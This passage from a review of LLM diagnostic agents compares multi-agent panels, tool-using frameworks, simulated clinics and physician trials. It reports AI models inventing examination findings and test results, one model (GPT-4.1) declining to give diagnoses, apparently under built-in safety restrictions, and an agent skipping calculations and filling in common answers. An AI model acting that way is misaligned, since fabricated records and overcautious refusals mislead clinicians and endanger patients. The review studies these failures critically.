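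The only information the panel had about the chest was that its shape was abnormal. In the second round of the transcript, the Gemini doctor described "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a pivotal finding, although rib gaps had come up only as a feature of the suspected disease. The Claude doctor praised the discovery, and the supervisor cited it in the panel's conclusion. The invented finding didn't produce the diagnosis, since the right disease was already in first place, but it made the panel far more certain than the evidence allowed.

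The second patient had stretch marks, high uric acid and failing kidneys. Working alone, o4-mini diagnosed this patient correctly, but the group did not. In the discussion, the o4-mini doctor initially ranked the correct diagnosis, a scarring disease of the kidney's filters, first. Gemini moved it down to sixth, and Claude dropped it in favour of hormonal and metabolic disorders. The o4-mini doctor dropped it too on its next turn, and it did not reappear.

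On three of the four sets, the mixed panel missed cases that the best single model or best one-company panel had solved, and these made up between 6.8% and 14.1% of all cases. Yuan and colleagues attribute these losses to correct answers being outvoted. Some may have been due to chance, because the models ran with enough randomness that rerunning the same model would also lose a few cases. On every set, the mixed panel gained at least as many cases as it lost.

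### The best evidence for real exchange

*Social Chain of Thought* comes closest to a fair test. The base model generates five specialist agents to suit the case. Each agent lists possible diagnoses separately, and the system merges the lists. Each agent then supports or challenges every disease on the merged list, questions the other agents, and defends or revises its position. The agents then rank the diseases and check for anything dangerous they have missed. The process takes seven rounds.

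Coburn and colleagues ran it on 570 short case descriptions. Each has between two and seven reference diagnoses, so recall here means the share of those diagnoses that appear in the final list. Precision is the share of the listed diagnoses that are correct, and F1 combines the two. These are the results with the model Qwen 2.5 32B:

| Set-up | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 53.1% | 47.2% | 49.3% |
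| One agent, all seven rounds | 47.6% | 58.0% | 50.9% |
| Three agents, all seven rounds | 56.2% | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| Five agents, all seven rounds | 60.7% | 50.9% | 53.1% |
| 35 separate answers and a vote | 53.7% | 40.3% | 45.4% |

Five agents over seven rounds make 35 passes through the model, as many as in the bottom row. This is the only comparison in this section that even roughly matches compute, though agents that read one another's messages process more text per pass. The panel's recall of the reference diagnoses was seven points higher than the vote's, and it gave fewer wrong diagnoses. Longer lists can't explain the higher recall, since the scores imply that the vote's lists were, if anything, longer. The seven-step procedure alone can't explain it either, because a single agent following the same steps had lower recall than the plain answer.

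Several agents with different roles beat one model sampled 35 times. It is less clear that the agents needed to respond to each other, because the 35 answers came from one prompt with no specialist roles, and no version pooled the specialists' lists without the debate. Across the tested models, the panel had already agreed on most of the correct diagnoses before the debate, and only about 11% gained its agreement during it.

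The debate seems to matter more on difficult cases. With Qwen 2.5 32B, the agents agreed late on 7% of the correct diagnoses in the easiest quarter of cases and 19% in the hardest. The share was 36% in cases where the plain answer contained none of the reference diagnoses. Coburn and colleagues take this as a sign that agents improve by responding to one another. They may be right, but some of those diagnoses were probably on one specialist's list from the start and might have been kept if the lists had simply been pooled.

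They also report that the panels were at least partly right in an average of 48 of the 89 cases where a plain answer had failed completely. Any method would recover some of these cases on a second attempt, as with the hard questions in MedicalAgentsBench.

Newer models benefited less clearly. Recall rose by 12.0 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but precision fell by 7.1 and 5.2, and both ended with a slightly lower F1 than their plain answers. Neither model was tested against the 35-answer control, so the evidence that exchange helps comes almost entirely from Qwen 2.5 32B, which is now an old model.

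### Better reports and divided work

In Bokov and colleagues' study, the panels' second opinions clearly improved on the main specialist's opinion, but the gain was small on the criterion that matters most for diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 3, the final structured reports scored 0.52 points higher for prioritising the patient's problems, but only 0.11 higher for the quality of the clinical conclusion, which includes agreement with the published diagnosis. The model judge was also least reliable when scoring the clinical conclusion.

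The choice of model affected scores much more than the report format did. The best and worst of the eight models were 0.57 points apart on the final structured reports, while asking for a structured report instead of free text changed a model's score by at most 0.06. Longer discussions weren't associated with better reports. Reports that the whole panel accepted after one round averaged 2.53, and those that took three or more rounds averaged 2.44, even though the judge rated the cases as about equally complex.

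These results don't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of extra compute. A full run used more than 100,000 tokens per case on average, far more than one specialist's opinion required, and Bokov and colleagues state that they did not compare the systems at equal compute.

Some "multi-agent" gains involve no discussion among the agents. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues, 2025; not the MA-RAG team) describes a system that checks for seven signs that a headache has a dangerous cause, including sudden onset and a swollen optic nerve. A coordinating agent reads the case and sends it to the relevant specialist agents, each of which checks for one sign. The specialists work in parallel and never see one another's answers.

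The researchers tested five open models on 90 cases, with either a short question for each sign or the criteria from clinical guidelines. The scores are F1:

| Base model | Single model, short questions | Single model, guidelines | Agents, short questions | Agents, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
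| Qwen 8B | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

With short questions, the agents beat the single model only for the largest Qwen. When both had the same guidelines, the agents won in all five cases. However, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better alone with short questions (0.530) than as a team with guidelines (0.519).

The most likely reason is that a model handles one page of criteria better than seven at once. The agents also made more calls, so the two systems didn't use equal compute, and with only 90 cases the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the gain comes from dividing the work, a clinic could get the same benefit by asking one model seven separate questions, each with its own part of the guideline.

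## Do tools and simulated clinics raise accuracy?

Most of the panels in the last section read a complete written case. Diagnosis is harder when a system has to collect the findings itself, because it may never ask about a finding the diagnosis depends on. Tools such as web search or a calculator may recover some of the lost accuracy.

Suppose a model names the right disease for 80 of 100 patients when it reads their full files, 50 when it has to question them, and 58 when it can also search the web. Having to question patients lowers the number of correct diagnoses by 30, and search raises it by eight. Agents therefore appear to improve diagnosis if the 58 is compared with the 50, and to worsen it if the 58 is compared with the 80.

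### What an encounter costs

In Schmidgall and colleagues' AgentClinic, the doctor agent runs on the model under test. It starts with a one-line task, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain, and has 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. It can use a turn to question the patient agent, which is given the symptoms and history but not the disease, or to request a test from the measurement agent, which has the results. A moderator agent then checks whether the final diagnosis matches the correct one.

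AgentClinic takes its main set of 215 cases from MedQA's board-exam questions. GPT-4o, which scored 88.2% on MedQA in Shao and colleagues' tests, diagnosed only 34.2% of the AgentClinic patients correctly. Of the 11 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 62.1%, while GPT-4 scored 51.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 4.5%. In the worst case, a model's accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its exam score. Three physicians averaged 54%, but their scores varied so much that the average is not very informative.

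Having to gather information explains only part of this fall, because the encounter also lacks the exam's four answer options and the simulation makes mistakes. Three clinicians who rated 20 of the conversations noticed that the measurement agent sometimes left out test values.

A cleaner test used 120 cases with medical images, in which the doctor agent either received the image at the start or had to request it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 37.2% when it received the image and 35.4% when it had to ask, while GPT-4's was 27.7% and 25.4%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but asking to see an image is one of the easier decisions a doctor makes, so harder decisions might lower accuracy more.

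Schmidgall and colleagues also found that GPT-4 uncovered 72% of the relevant facts in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in the cases it got wrong. Better questioning probably helped, but the gap is modest, and GPT-4 had most of the facts even when it failed.

More turns helped GPT-4 only up to a point. Its accuracy was 25% with ten turns, 52% with 20 and 43% with 30. With ten turns it often gave no diagnosis, and with 30 the long conversation may have become hard to process. *KlinikeBench* (September 2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in much newer models. GPT-6 Astra met a strict standard of success in 28% of cases with 32 steps and 36% with no limit, while Claude Opus 5 peaked at 40% with 60 steps. Every score in that comparison is an even number, which suggests about 50 cases, so GPT-6 Astra's eight-point gain would be about four patients.

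The model that plays the patient can also affect accuracy. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did. The GPT-3.5 patients tended to repeat the question back, while the GPT-4 patients volunteered new details, such as a run of recent colds. The gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral patients amounts to about 13 cases, which could be chance. Still, a patient that volunteers details makes the test easier, so scores from studies with different patient models aren't directly comparable.

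### Do newer models lose less?

The effect of having to interview a patient now varies widely between models. *KlinikeBench* gave models either a full written intake, with the patient's complaint, history and medications, or a patient to interview. Across 333 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher with the interview than with the written intake, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4% and DeepSeek-V4 Flash from 64.2% to 18.0%. The two DeepSeek models' nearly equal written scores did not predict how badly either would do when interviewing a patient.

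The written intake seems to have contained no test results, so the interview may have given GPT-5.4 access to more evidence. The model's gain therefore doesn't show that interviewing is better than reading.

*VeriDx* (2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that most did substantially worse when they had to work through a case in sequence. The models often kept adding diseases to the list and failed to narrow it when new evidence arrived. For example, if a test showed that the tired man had low sodium, such a model might add three more causes of low sodium instead of moving Addison's disease to the top.

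A model can also abandon a correct diagnosis in later rounds. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 12 correct diagnoses out of 20 in the first round to 16 in the third, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 13 to 7. Gemini corrected two of its early mistakes but abandoned eight correct diagnoses. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models reliably, but missing information does not easily explain Gemini's drop, since it had already named the correct disease in those eight cases.

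*Hx2Dx* (2026) has the best design for measuring this drop in accuracy. It pairs each simulated encounter with a static version that puts the referral, the patient's whole script and every test result into one prompt. The same grader marks both versions, and neither offers answer options. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from having to find the evidence or from handling it in conversation.

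### OpenManus in the simulated clinic

Measuring how much accuracy tools recover requires changing only the tools and keeping the model and the encounter the same. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with OpenManus, the general-purpose agent framework that did well at data analysis in MedAgentBoard. OpenManus can browse the web, run code and edit files. Every version ran on Meta's Llama-4, and GPT-4o-mini simulated the patient.

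These are the results on 214 AgentClinic cases from MedQA:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Time per case | Web searches in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32 s | – |
| Plain OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39 s | 264 |
| With a medical prompt | 56.5% | 142,316 | 55 s | 499 |
| With a medical prompt and encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 69 s | 2,049 |

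The best version diagnosed 19 more patients than Llama-4 alone and used almost 12 times as many tokens. The difference was not statistically significant.

Tools may not have caused most of the gain. Plain OpenManus already had them and did slightly worse than Llama-4 alone. The largest improvement came from the medical prompt, which told the agent to act as a physician's assistant and included worked examples. Llama-4 alone never received that prompt and might have improved just as much with it. Encouraging the agent to use tools led to correct diagnoses for eight more patients. That version made about ten searches per case, but it also averaged 9.2 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.5 for plain OpenManus, so those eight diagnoses may have come from having more information about each patient.

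On 200 cases from real hospital records, the best version of OpenManus scored 28.0%. The article gives two scores for Llama-4 alone, 24.0% in the text and 21.0% in a table. The lower score is probably right, because it fits the table's confidence interval and the seven-point gain reported elsewhere in the article. The gain is not significant with either score.

On Shao and colleagues' 862 hard questions, which involve no patient interview, OpenManus raised Llama-4's accuracy from 23.2% to 30.3%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Llama-4 alone produced 276 tokens per question, compared with 29,150 for the agent, and Liu and colleagues did not test the model alone with a chain of thought. The questions also come from public collections, so a web search could occasionally have found a question along with its answer.

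GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% on the same questions without any framework. OpenManus scored higher, but not significantly, so switching to GPT-4.1 alone would have brought most of the gain with about a hundredth of the tokens.

### Why GPT-4.1 scored 1.4%

GPT-4.1 did very well on the hard questions, but in the simulated clinic it diagnosed only three of the 214 MedQA patients because it hardly ever committed to a diagnosis.

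Liu and colleagues report exactly how often GPT-4.1 reached the turn limit without an answer only for the 120 cases with images. This happened in 93.3% of them when the model received the image at the start, and in 94.1% when it had to ask for it. It therefore answered about eight cases in the first version, getting four right, and about seven in the second, getting three right. The rate was probably similar in the cases without images. The researchers attribute the missing answers to the model's built-in safety restrictions. Google's medical model MedGemma did not reach a diagnosis in any encounter.

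Refusing to diagnose would be a serious fault in a diagnostic system, so counting it as a failure is reasonable. But GPT-4.1's score of 1.4% doesn't measure its medical knowledge, and a different prompt might have changed the score completely. Any framework that only got GPT-4.1 to answer would appear to make it many times more accurate.

### Invented answers and test results

An agent that has to gather findings can also make them up. Liu and colleagues read OpenManus's reasoning and counted two kinds of fabrication. The agent either asked the patient a question and then assumed the answer, or made up the result of a test it had never requested. With the tired man, it might ask whether his skin had darkened and carry on as if he had said yes.

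A second copy of Llama-4 filtered the agent's messages before they reached the patient. The researchers counted an invention as blocked if the agent did not treat it as a fact in the conversation. On the MedQA cases, they found:

| Version of OpenManus | Inventions | Not blocked | Patients affected by unblocked inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 728 | 196 | 149 of 214 |
| With a medical prompt | 512 | 113 | 93 of 214 |
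| With tools encouraged as well | 461 | 94 | 77 of 214 |

Almost every case contained at least one invention, even with the best version. Within that version, the filter blocked 814 of 986 inventions across the MedQA and hospital cases, or 83%. The article's headline figure, that safeguards removed 89.9% of inventions, is too high. It compares the inventions left in the best version with the total in the plain version, so it combines the effect of the filter with that of better prompts.

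OpenManus was about as accurate in the affected cases as in the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that inventing a finding sometimes led the agent to gather more information. The agent may also have often guessed correctly, since a model that guesses the right disease will tend to invent findings that fit it. This would keep the accuracy score up, but it could still put a real patient at risk because their record would contain a test that nobody had done. The researchers did not count inventions by Llama-4 alone, so it is unclear whether the agent framework made the problem worse.

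### Tools that get in the way

A stronger model than Llama-4, which dates from 2025, might make better use of the same tools. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 107 tasks that involve scans, tissue slides or medical documents. An agent has five tools, for jobs such as describing an image, reading printed text and searching for information. A typical task takes about three steps. Some tasks are not diagnoses, such as finding the size of a mass or identifying the stain used on a slide.

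Three conditions separate the value of the tools from the difficulty of choosing them:

| Model | No tools | Chooses its own tools | Told which tool to use next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 31.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 31.3% | 66.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 23.1% | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | – | 21.6% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by almost half when it had to manage tools. Telling it which tool to use recovered much of the loss, but it still did worse than with no tools, possibly because it reads images better than the tool that describes them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35 points higher when told which tool to use, but its score without tools is missing, so we can't tell whether tools helped it overall. Naming the next tool also gives the model a hint, since an instruction to read the printed labels reveals that the labels matter.

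Most failures happened before medical reasoning could go wrong. Across all 18 models, 64% of runs had an error in the format or handling of a tool call, and almost all used fewer tools than the reference solution. Many of the models are small, and the strict format may suit some better than others. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the main problem is controlling the tools rather than medical knowledge, and the GPT-5.4 results support this conclusion.

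### Which tools help which models?

Calculators with the medical formula built in have the best evidence of raising accuracy. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes a study by Goodell and colleagues in which dedicated clinical calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for a Llama-based agent and from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based one. The calculators also worked better than document search or letting the agent write its own code.

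An ordinary calculator is much less reliable than a tool built for a specific clinical calculation. Warner and colleagues gave many models a simple calculator and a tool for running code, then tested them on 1,100 clinical calculations. Some models, including MiniMax M2, improved a lot, but others barely changed or got worse. To estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, for example, a model with an ordinary calculator still has to remember the formula and enter it correctly, while a dedicated tool needs only the patient's age, sex and blood result.

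Strong models also sometimes did not use their tools or the results they got from them. Warner and colleagues examined questions on which having tools had led to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 had 54 such questions and never used a tool in 44% of them. Gemini 3 Pro had 44, and in 13 of them it received the correct result from a tool but submitted a different one. These models had less to gain from a calculator because they could already do much of the arithmetic.

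AgentClinic tested six "tools", and the largest reported gain came from a notebook that persists from one patient to the next. Two others are textbook search and web search. The remaining three are really ways of prompting: chain of thought, chain of thought with one example, and reflection, in which the model reviews its reasoning.

| Model | Best reported result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1% with the notebook | Averaged 51.3% across the tools |
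| GPT-4 | 43.9% with web search | 42.2% with reflection |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% with the notebook | Moderate gains with most tools |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.1% with the notebook and with reflection | Gained with the tools on average |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gains with reflection and web search | Slightly worse with some others |
| GPT-3.5 | No gain from any tool | Textbook search did the most damage, a 27.1% drop |

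The notebook raised Llama 3's accuracy from a very weak level, about 21%, to about 41%, roughly the level of GPT-4o. This is the "92% relative improvement" in the paper's abstract. But reflection, which needs no outside information, seems to have helped Llama 3 just as much.

The baselines are also unclear. In the main AgentClinic test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 each scored higher without tools than with any tool in this table. Schmidgall and colleagues still describe GPT-4's results with tools as improvements, so they must have compared them with a lower score, perhaps the 40.2% that GPT-4 reached on English cases in a separate comparison of languages.

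After each case, the system checks the model's diagnosis against the correct answer. If the model was right, it writes down what worked in the notebook, and the system retrieves the most relevant notes for later patients. A clinic could rarely give such immediate feedback, as doctors often wait weeks to learn whether they were right and sometimes never do. The notes can also be very general, such as a reminder to consider when the symptoms began. Perhaps they helped Llama 3 mainly by teaching it how to run a consultation, which GPT-4 and Claude needed less.

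Memory can help a stronger model on routine work. Warner and colleagues cite a test in which memory raised GPT-4.1's success rate on electronic health record tasks from 91% to 98%. That memory also depended on feedback, since the system added an instruction after each failure.

**Search** brings smaller gains, which depend on the source. *HeartAgent* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing heart disease that draws on the web, a bank of past cases and a curated collection of medical texts. The researchers removed each source in turn from versions built on three open models and measured how often the right disease appeared in the top three. On average, that rate fell by about two percentage points without the web, nearly three without past cases, and between five and six without the curated texts. A hospital using one of these models would therefore do better to start with a good reference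 collection than with web search. For the strongest models, Kim and colleagues' audit gives little reason to expect gains even that large from general medical texts.

Imaging tools have mixed results. Giving OpenManus a medical-vision tool raised its accuracy on AgentClinic's image cases from 19.2% to 27.5% when the agent received the image at the start, and from 17.5% to 29.2% when it had to request the image. But Llama-4 without any framework scored 25.0% and 30.0% on the same cases, so the tool mostly recovered accuracy that was lost by using the framework.

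Some images are too large for any model to read without tools. A digital tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, and a CT scan consists of many slices. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark from a different team than the OpenManus study, tested six recent agents on 75 tasks built on raw data of this kind. The agents had software for opening, cropping and analysing the data. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. The benchmark has no version without tools, because most of the tasks would be impossible, so these scores don't show how much the tools add.

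With the same software, replacing Claude Opus 5 with its successor, Opus 5.5, raised the number of completed tasks from 24 to 43. On one task that combined 51 questions about patient records, Opus 5 skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. Opus 5.5 divided the work among four helper agents and answered all 51 questions correctly.

Results on images depended heavily on the kind of image. The two best agents each found the tumour areas in nine of ten tissue slides, but no agent passed more than three of ten CT tasks or two of ten MRI tasks. A CT task counted as a success only if every label was right. In the failed runs that the researchers reviewed, the agents opened the scans and inspected the slices or cropped regions they had chosen, but their answers still disagreed with the reference labels. A program trained to read scans might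 fix this problem, but a better browser or file viewer won't. Such a program seems worth trying because conventional image models beat every language model on radiology questions in MedAgentBoard.

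## Do benchmark gains carry over to patients?

In the tests described so far, no patient's care depended on the answer. A system with a higher score can still fail to help patients. It may be less accurate with real patients than its score suggests. A better diagnosis may also make no difference to what happens to the patient, because the doctor ignores it or the patient would have recovered anyway.

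### Cases the model has seen before

Many test cases come from published articles, and base models train on huge amounts of published text. A model's training data may therefore contain a test case and its diagnosis, a problem called contamination, which could let the model name the disease from memorized text.

Contamination raises a model's score, but it can make the gain from a framework look either too large or too small. Suppose a base model has memorized 60 of a test's 300 cases. It answers those correctly, along with 50% of the other 240, and scores 60%. A panel built on the same model answers the same 60 correctly, along with 60% of the others, and scores 68%. The measured gain is eight points, but the gain on new patients would be ten.

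If the framework helps the model remember material from its training, the benchmark overstates the framework's gain. Bokov and colleagues gave their models each article's title and DOI, a permanent identifier, before the panel stage. They acknowledge that this prevents them from separating memory from reasoning.

Researchers can test for memorization by comparing a model's scores on older cases with its scores on cases too recent for it to have seen. Nori and colleagues' AI systems tended to do better on the 56 most recent cases than on the full set. This is some evidence that memorization doesn't explain their scores, though the recent cases may have been easier. Private records, such as the Yale dermatology notes, are a stronger safeguard against memorization, and retrieval still helped the smaller Llama on those notes.

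A system that searches the web can also find a published case during the test, even if the case was not in the base model's training data. This may have inflated DeepRare's gains on published collections.

### From journal cases to an ordinary clinic

Journal cases are unusual and tidy. Bokov and colleagues note that the *New England Journal of Medicine* series does not reproduce the documentation, time pressure or mix of diseases in routine care.

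The mix of diseases matters because the same finding can point to different conclusions in different places. When Addison's disease and haemochromatosis were equally likely for the tired man, a low sodium result raised the probability of Addison's disease to 94%. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 tired patients at an ordinary clinic has Addison's disease, and that sodium is low in 80% of those patients and 5% of the others. For a tired patient with low sodium, the probability is then:

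(0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.016

More than 98% of such patients have something else. A panel that does well on journal cases because it readily suggests rare diseases could order many unnecessary tests in this clinic.

A system can also diagnose a patient correctly without examining them properly. In *KlinikeBench*, clinicians specified which questions the model must ask and which tools it must use in each simulated encounter. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of patients correctly but completed everything required in only 29.4% of encounters. This is a strict standard, since half the encounters require at least five tools and missing one means failure. Still, a model that guesses the diagnosis without ordering the confirming test would be dangerous when it guesses wrong.

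### Errors in the marking

If a model judge makes mistakes equally often for every system, real gains look smaller than they are. Suppose a system's true accuracy is *a*, and the judge rejects a share *m* of its right answers and accepts a share *n* of its wrong ones. Its reported accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*n*

When two systems' true accuracies differ by Δ, their reported scores differ by (1 − *m* − *n*)Δ. If *m* and *n* are both 12%, a true gain of 10 points is reported as 7.6 points.

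Grading errors that favour one system can make it score higher than another that is equally accurate. Suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time, and the judge never accepts a wrong answer. If the judge rejects 10% of the right answers from a system that replies briefly, but only 5% from one that gives long explanations, the first scores 54% and the second 57%.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians at real clinics in Kenya who had an AI tool with clinicians who did not. Physicians who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. GPT-4.1 also rated the study's visits, and by its ratings the reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%. The tool ran on GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, so GPT-4.1 may have favoured decisions that a related model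 had influenced.

Replacing the judge is a useful check. KlinikeBench tried four judges on 50 tasks and found that the ranking of eight models stayed fairly stable. But this check can't reveal a preference that all four judges share, such as one for long answers.

Even a perfect judge can only compare a model's answer with the reference diagnosis. When that reference is just a symptom, as it often is in ER-Reason, a model that correctly names the underlying disease may be marked wrong.

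### How certain is a three-point lead?

Many of the leads in earlier sections were about three points on a few hundred cases. Suppose system A gets 180 of 300 cases right (60%) and system B gets 189 right (63%). If each had seen a different set of 300 patients, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 300 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 300) = 0.040

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about −5 to +11 points. B could therefore be clearly better than A or somewhat worse.

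Testing both systems on the same cases gives a narrower interval, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 45 cases, with B right on 27 and A right on 18. The standard error is now:

√(45 − 9² / 300) / 300 = 0.022

The interval shrinks to between −1.4 and +7.4 points, which still includes zero. With the same rate of disagreement, a test would need about 1,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point lead. Few of the comparisons between frameworks used that many cases.

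These intervals account only for chance in which cases were included in the test. They don't account for contamination, biased marking or the difference between journal cases and ordinary patients, and adding more cases of the same kind would fix none of these problems.

### What happens when physicians use a model?

In the near future, most of these systems would probably advise a doctor rather than replace one. The patient's care would then depend on the doctor's final decision, which a good model does not always improve.

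Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial of GPT-4 is the best-known example, though the model is now very old. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the quality of their reasoning, including the diseases they considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

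*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports an adjusted difference of two points between the two groups of physicians, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The trial showed that access alone produced much less benefit than GPT-4's own score would suggest, but it didn't show that the model was useless to physicians.

A later trial assessed physicians' decisions about treatment and further tests. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomised 92 physicians, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher across five cases than those without it. They also took about two minutes longer per case.

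Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that physicians needed a better way to work with the model. They wrote a prompt that made GPT-4 analyse the case, compare its answer with the physician's, criticise both and invite discussion. They then randomised 70 physicians to see the model's opinion either before or after forming their own. The trial used the same cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues' trial:

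| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the model's opinion second | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

(The article's abstract gives 90% for the model alone, which seems to be the median.)

Both ways of using the model beat conventional resources, by 6.8 and 9.9 points, and both differences were statistically significant. The cases had never been made public, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised them. However, the 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the model's opinion second, rather than from a separate group (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 preprint). Thinking about the case again might have raised these physicians' scores slightly even without AI. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with the physicians who saw the opinion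 first, because they were a different randomised group.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2024 result to the design of the collaboration. They may be right, but no group in their trial used plain GPT-4, and their physicians may have been more used to chatbots than those in the earlier trial. A gain of 6.8 points also lies within the 2024 trial's confidence interval, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

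GPT-4's second opinion was less independent than the researchers intended. They had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of cases where it received both together, 48% of its lists included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When it received the case alone, 3% of its lists included all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked without AI. The physician's answer seems to have influenced the model's, much as the first answer in a panel of agents can influence the rest.

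The advice occasionally made physicians' answers worse. Among the physicians who saw it second, the combined score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Larger gains are possible where physicians know less. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases of rare disease, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% for mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% for senior ones. The study had no group that tried again without help, so the suggestions' true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

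Pooled evidence suggests that LLM assistance makes physicians' diagnoses slightly more accurate on average. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Feuerriegel and colleagues, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average physician from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

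*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria and had far less data for each question. Two studies of accuracy gave a risk ratio of 1.59, which would mean 59% more correct answers with AI, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide for the estimate to be useful. Two studies of overall diagnostic and management scores gave a gain of 4.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 9.1. The range of effects to expect in a new setting was much wider, from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

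### AMIE with patients in Boston

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE on patients with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.5, keeps a running summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and a list of missing information, and uses them to choose its next question. One hundred patients typed their answers to AMIE up to five days before their appointment. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it, but never had to.

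Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output used the patient's records to decide the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 56% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, in its top three for 75%, and somewhere on its list for 90%. With so few patients, the true figure for first place could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%.

Testing on these clinic patients is much more realistic than testing on journal cases. The patients came to the clinic after Gemini's training data ended in January 2025, so the model can't have memorised their cases. They also described their problems in their own words, and two turned out to want help with something other than the complaint listed on their appointment.

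The reference diagnoses are weaker because 52 of the 98 rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. The clinic's doctors also received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. If a doctor accepted one of its suggestions and wrote it in the record, AMIE could later be scored as correct because its own list had influenced the reference diagnosis. Accuracy tended to be higher for the untested diagnoses, which is consistent with that influence, but many of those patients probably also had simpler problems.

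In a blinded comparison, physicians rated AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, who had the advantage of examining the patient. They rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The patients tended to be younger than the clinic's typical patients, and all of them had to have a computer and speak English as their primary language. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

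### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest tests in ordinary care have been of AI Consult, the tool in Korom and colleagues' study. It runs in the record system of Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most patients there. GPT-4o checks the notes as the clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning but does not have to act on it.

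After the first study, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a larger test of patient outcomes. Both studies randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool:

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
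| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,347 patients analysed |
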